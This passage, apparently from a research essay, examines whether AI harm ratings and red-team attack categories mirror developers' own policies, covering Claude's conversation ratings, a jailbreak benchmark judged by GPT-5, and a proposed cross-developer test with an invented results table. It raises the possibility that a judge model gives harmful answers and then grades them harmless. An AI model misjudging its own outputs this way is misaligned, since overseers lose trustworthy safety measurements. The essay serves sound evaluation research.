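Anthropic wrote the scale, which gives one example per level. A chat about favourite books is a 1, a heated but civil debate about politics is a 2, and a conversation about possible self-harm is a 4. Explicit threats of violence or illegal activities are a 5. The scale doesn't define harm or include an example of pressure within a family. To rate the letter to the aunt, Claude would have to rely on what it had learned in training, so both the prompt and the training would influence this rating.

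Treating Claude's ratings as ground truth, Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also looked at clusters where Claude was more concerned than the classifiers, and found that the classifiers had missed translations of sexually explicit material, which break Anthropic's policy. These disagreements show that Claude's ratings don't simply copy the classifiers.

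Agreement between two products of the same company is ambiguous, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the rating C and the flag rate F each combine three independent parts:

C = H + D + e₁ and F = H + D + e₂

H is the harm that outside judges would also recognize, D is the company's own view of harm, and e₁ and e₂ are the separate errors of the two tools. If C and F each have a variance of 1, the correlation between them is

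r = Var(H) + Var(D)

A correlation of 0.71 is consistent with Var(H) = 0.71 and Var(D) = 0, in which case the company's own view (D) contributes nothing to the agreement. It is equally consistent with Var(H) = 0.41 and Var(D) = 0.30, in which case that view accounts for much of the agreement. Only a measure that excludes D can distinguish the two cases. The ratings' correlation of 0.84 with human judgements can't, because only a small number of staff could read the conversations, so the human reviewers were presumably Anthropic employees.

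Comparing cluster averages also tends to give a higher correlation than comparing single conversations, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The method can find an error only where the two tools disagree. If both gave a low score to a cluster of letters like the one to the aunt, the scores would agree and nobody would have a reason to check them. The published chart leaves out clusters with an average rating below 1.75, so such a cluster might not appear.

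*MMJailBench* raises a similar question about OpenAI. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and GPT-5 was also the safest of the 16 models, with an attack success rate of 2.2%. A shared idea of harm could have lowered that figure, because GPT-5 may give harmful answers and then classify them as harmless. This can't explain everything, since the same judge gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the second-lowest rate, at 9.0%.

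### A test across developers

A direct test of premise 4 would have models from several developers categorize the same attacks and compare each result with every developer's published policy. If models import their developers' taxonomies, each model's categories should match its own developer's policy more closely than other models' categories do, whereas if models only share a convention, there should be no such difference. No published study appears to have done this with red-team attacks.

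The test could work as follows:

1. Choose attacks that the policies treat differently, such as requests for campaign speeches, gambling schemes or explicit fiction. Attacks that every policy prohibits in similar terms, such as requests for a nerve agent, can't reveal a difference.
2. Turn each policy into a codebook and have people who work for none of the companies sort the attacks by each codebook.
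3. Have each model sort the same attacks into categories of its own, with one neutral set of prompts that contains no list of harms.
4. Compare every model's grouping with every policy's grouping using the adjusted Rand index.

The table gives invented results for three developers, A, B and C. No one has measured these numbers.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **0.50** | 0.41 | 0.34 |
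| Model B | 0.47 | **0.45** | 0.33 |
| Model C | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.37** |

Read across the rows, the table seems to refute import, because all three models match policy A best. But policy A may simply have clearer categories that any model would reproduce. Read down the columns, the table shows that the best match for each policy is the model of the same developer. The comparison should therefore remove the general advantage of some policies and some models. One simple statistic does so:

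D = (average of the bold cells) − (average of the other cells)

Each row and column has one bold cell and two others, so a policy that scores high with every model raises both averages equally. Here D = 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04. A D near zero would support the shared convention, and a clearly positive D would support import.

Even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence with three developers. Three models can be paired with three policies in only six ways, so the true pairing would rank first by chance one time in six. With five developers there are 120 pairings, and chance would produce the same pattern less than 1% of the time. Adding models from the same companies would make the figures less noisy but would not add pairings.

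The size of D matters too. In the invented table, the effect of sharing a developer is smaller than the difference of about 0.13 between policies A and C. The little existing evidence also suggests a small effect, since the four Anthropic models in the interview study agreed with one another only slightly more than the four models from other companies did.

A second round should give every model the same codebook, written to conflict with several of the policies. If *import* appears in the first round but disappears in the second, it would be a default that a red team can override with instructions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) is a precedent for this design. It gave models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic one fixed policy for preventing leaks of confidential data, and had each model classify the same 927 prompts.

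Researchers would need closely related models with different training to find out where an effect comes from. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) studies how models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and pairs each of four moderation models with the general-purpose model it is based on. The same pairing on attack data would show how much moderation training changes the categories. Comparing a chat model with its version from before safety training would come closer to what Casanova and colleagues recommend.

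It would be harder to tell whether a model's labels come from its own developer's taxonomy because other companies' policies are probably in its training data, and some models are trained on the outputs of another company's model. Policies also change, so researchers would have to choose the version most likely to have influenced each model's training. *AIR 2024* compares both the 2023 and the 2024 versions of OpenAI's policy, and it distinguishes rules for a company's whole platform from rules for a single open model. A company's internal guidelines may also differ from anything it has published.

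The test also can't detect a gap that all the policies share. If none of them has a category for elder abuse and none of the models creates one, D stays the same. Only people who sort some of the attacks without a list could find that gap.

A red team can run a smaller check on its own codebook, adapted from the experiment by Li and colleagues. The team takes attacks that the model has labelled as fraud, deletes the fraud entry from the codebook and has the model label the attacks again, with "no category fits" among the options. If the model still answers "fraud", or moves nearly all of the attacks to a neighbouring category whose definition excludes them, it isn't applying the codebook as written. The check doesn't show whether the model's concept of fraud came from its developer or from the rest of its training, but it identifies the entries where people need to read the attacks themselves.
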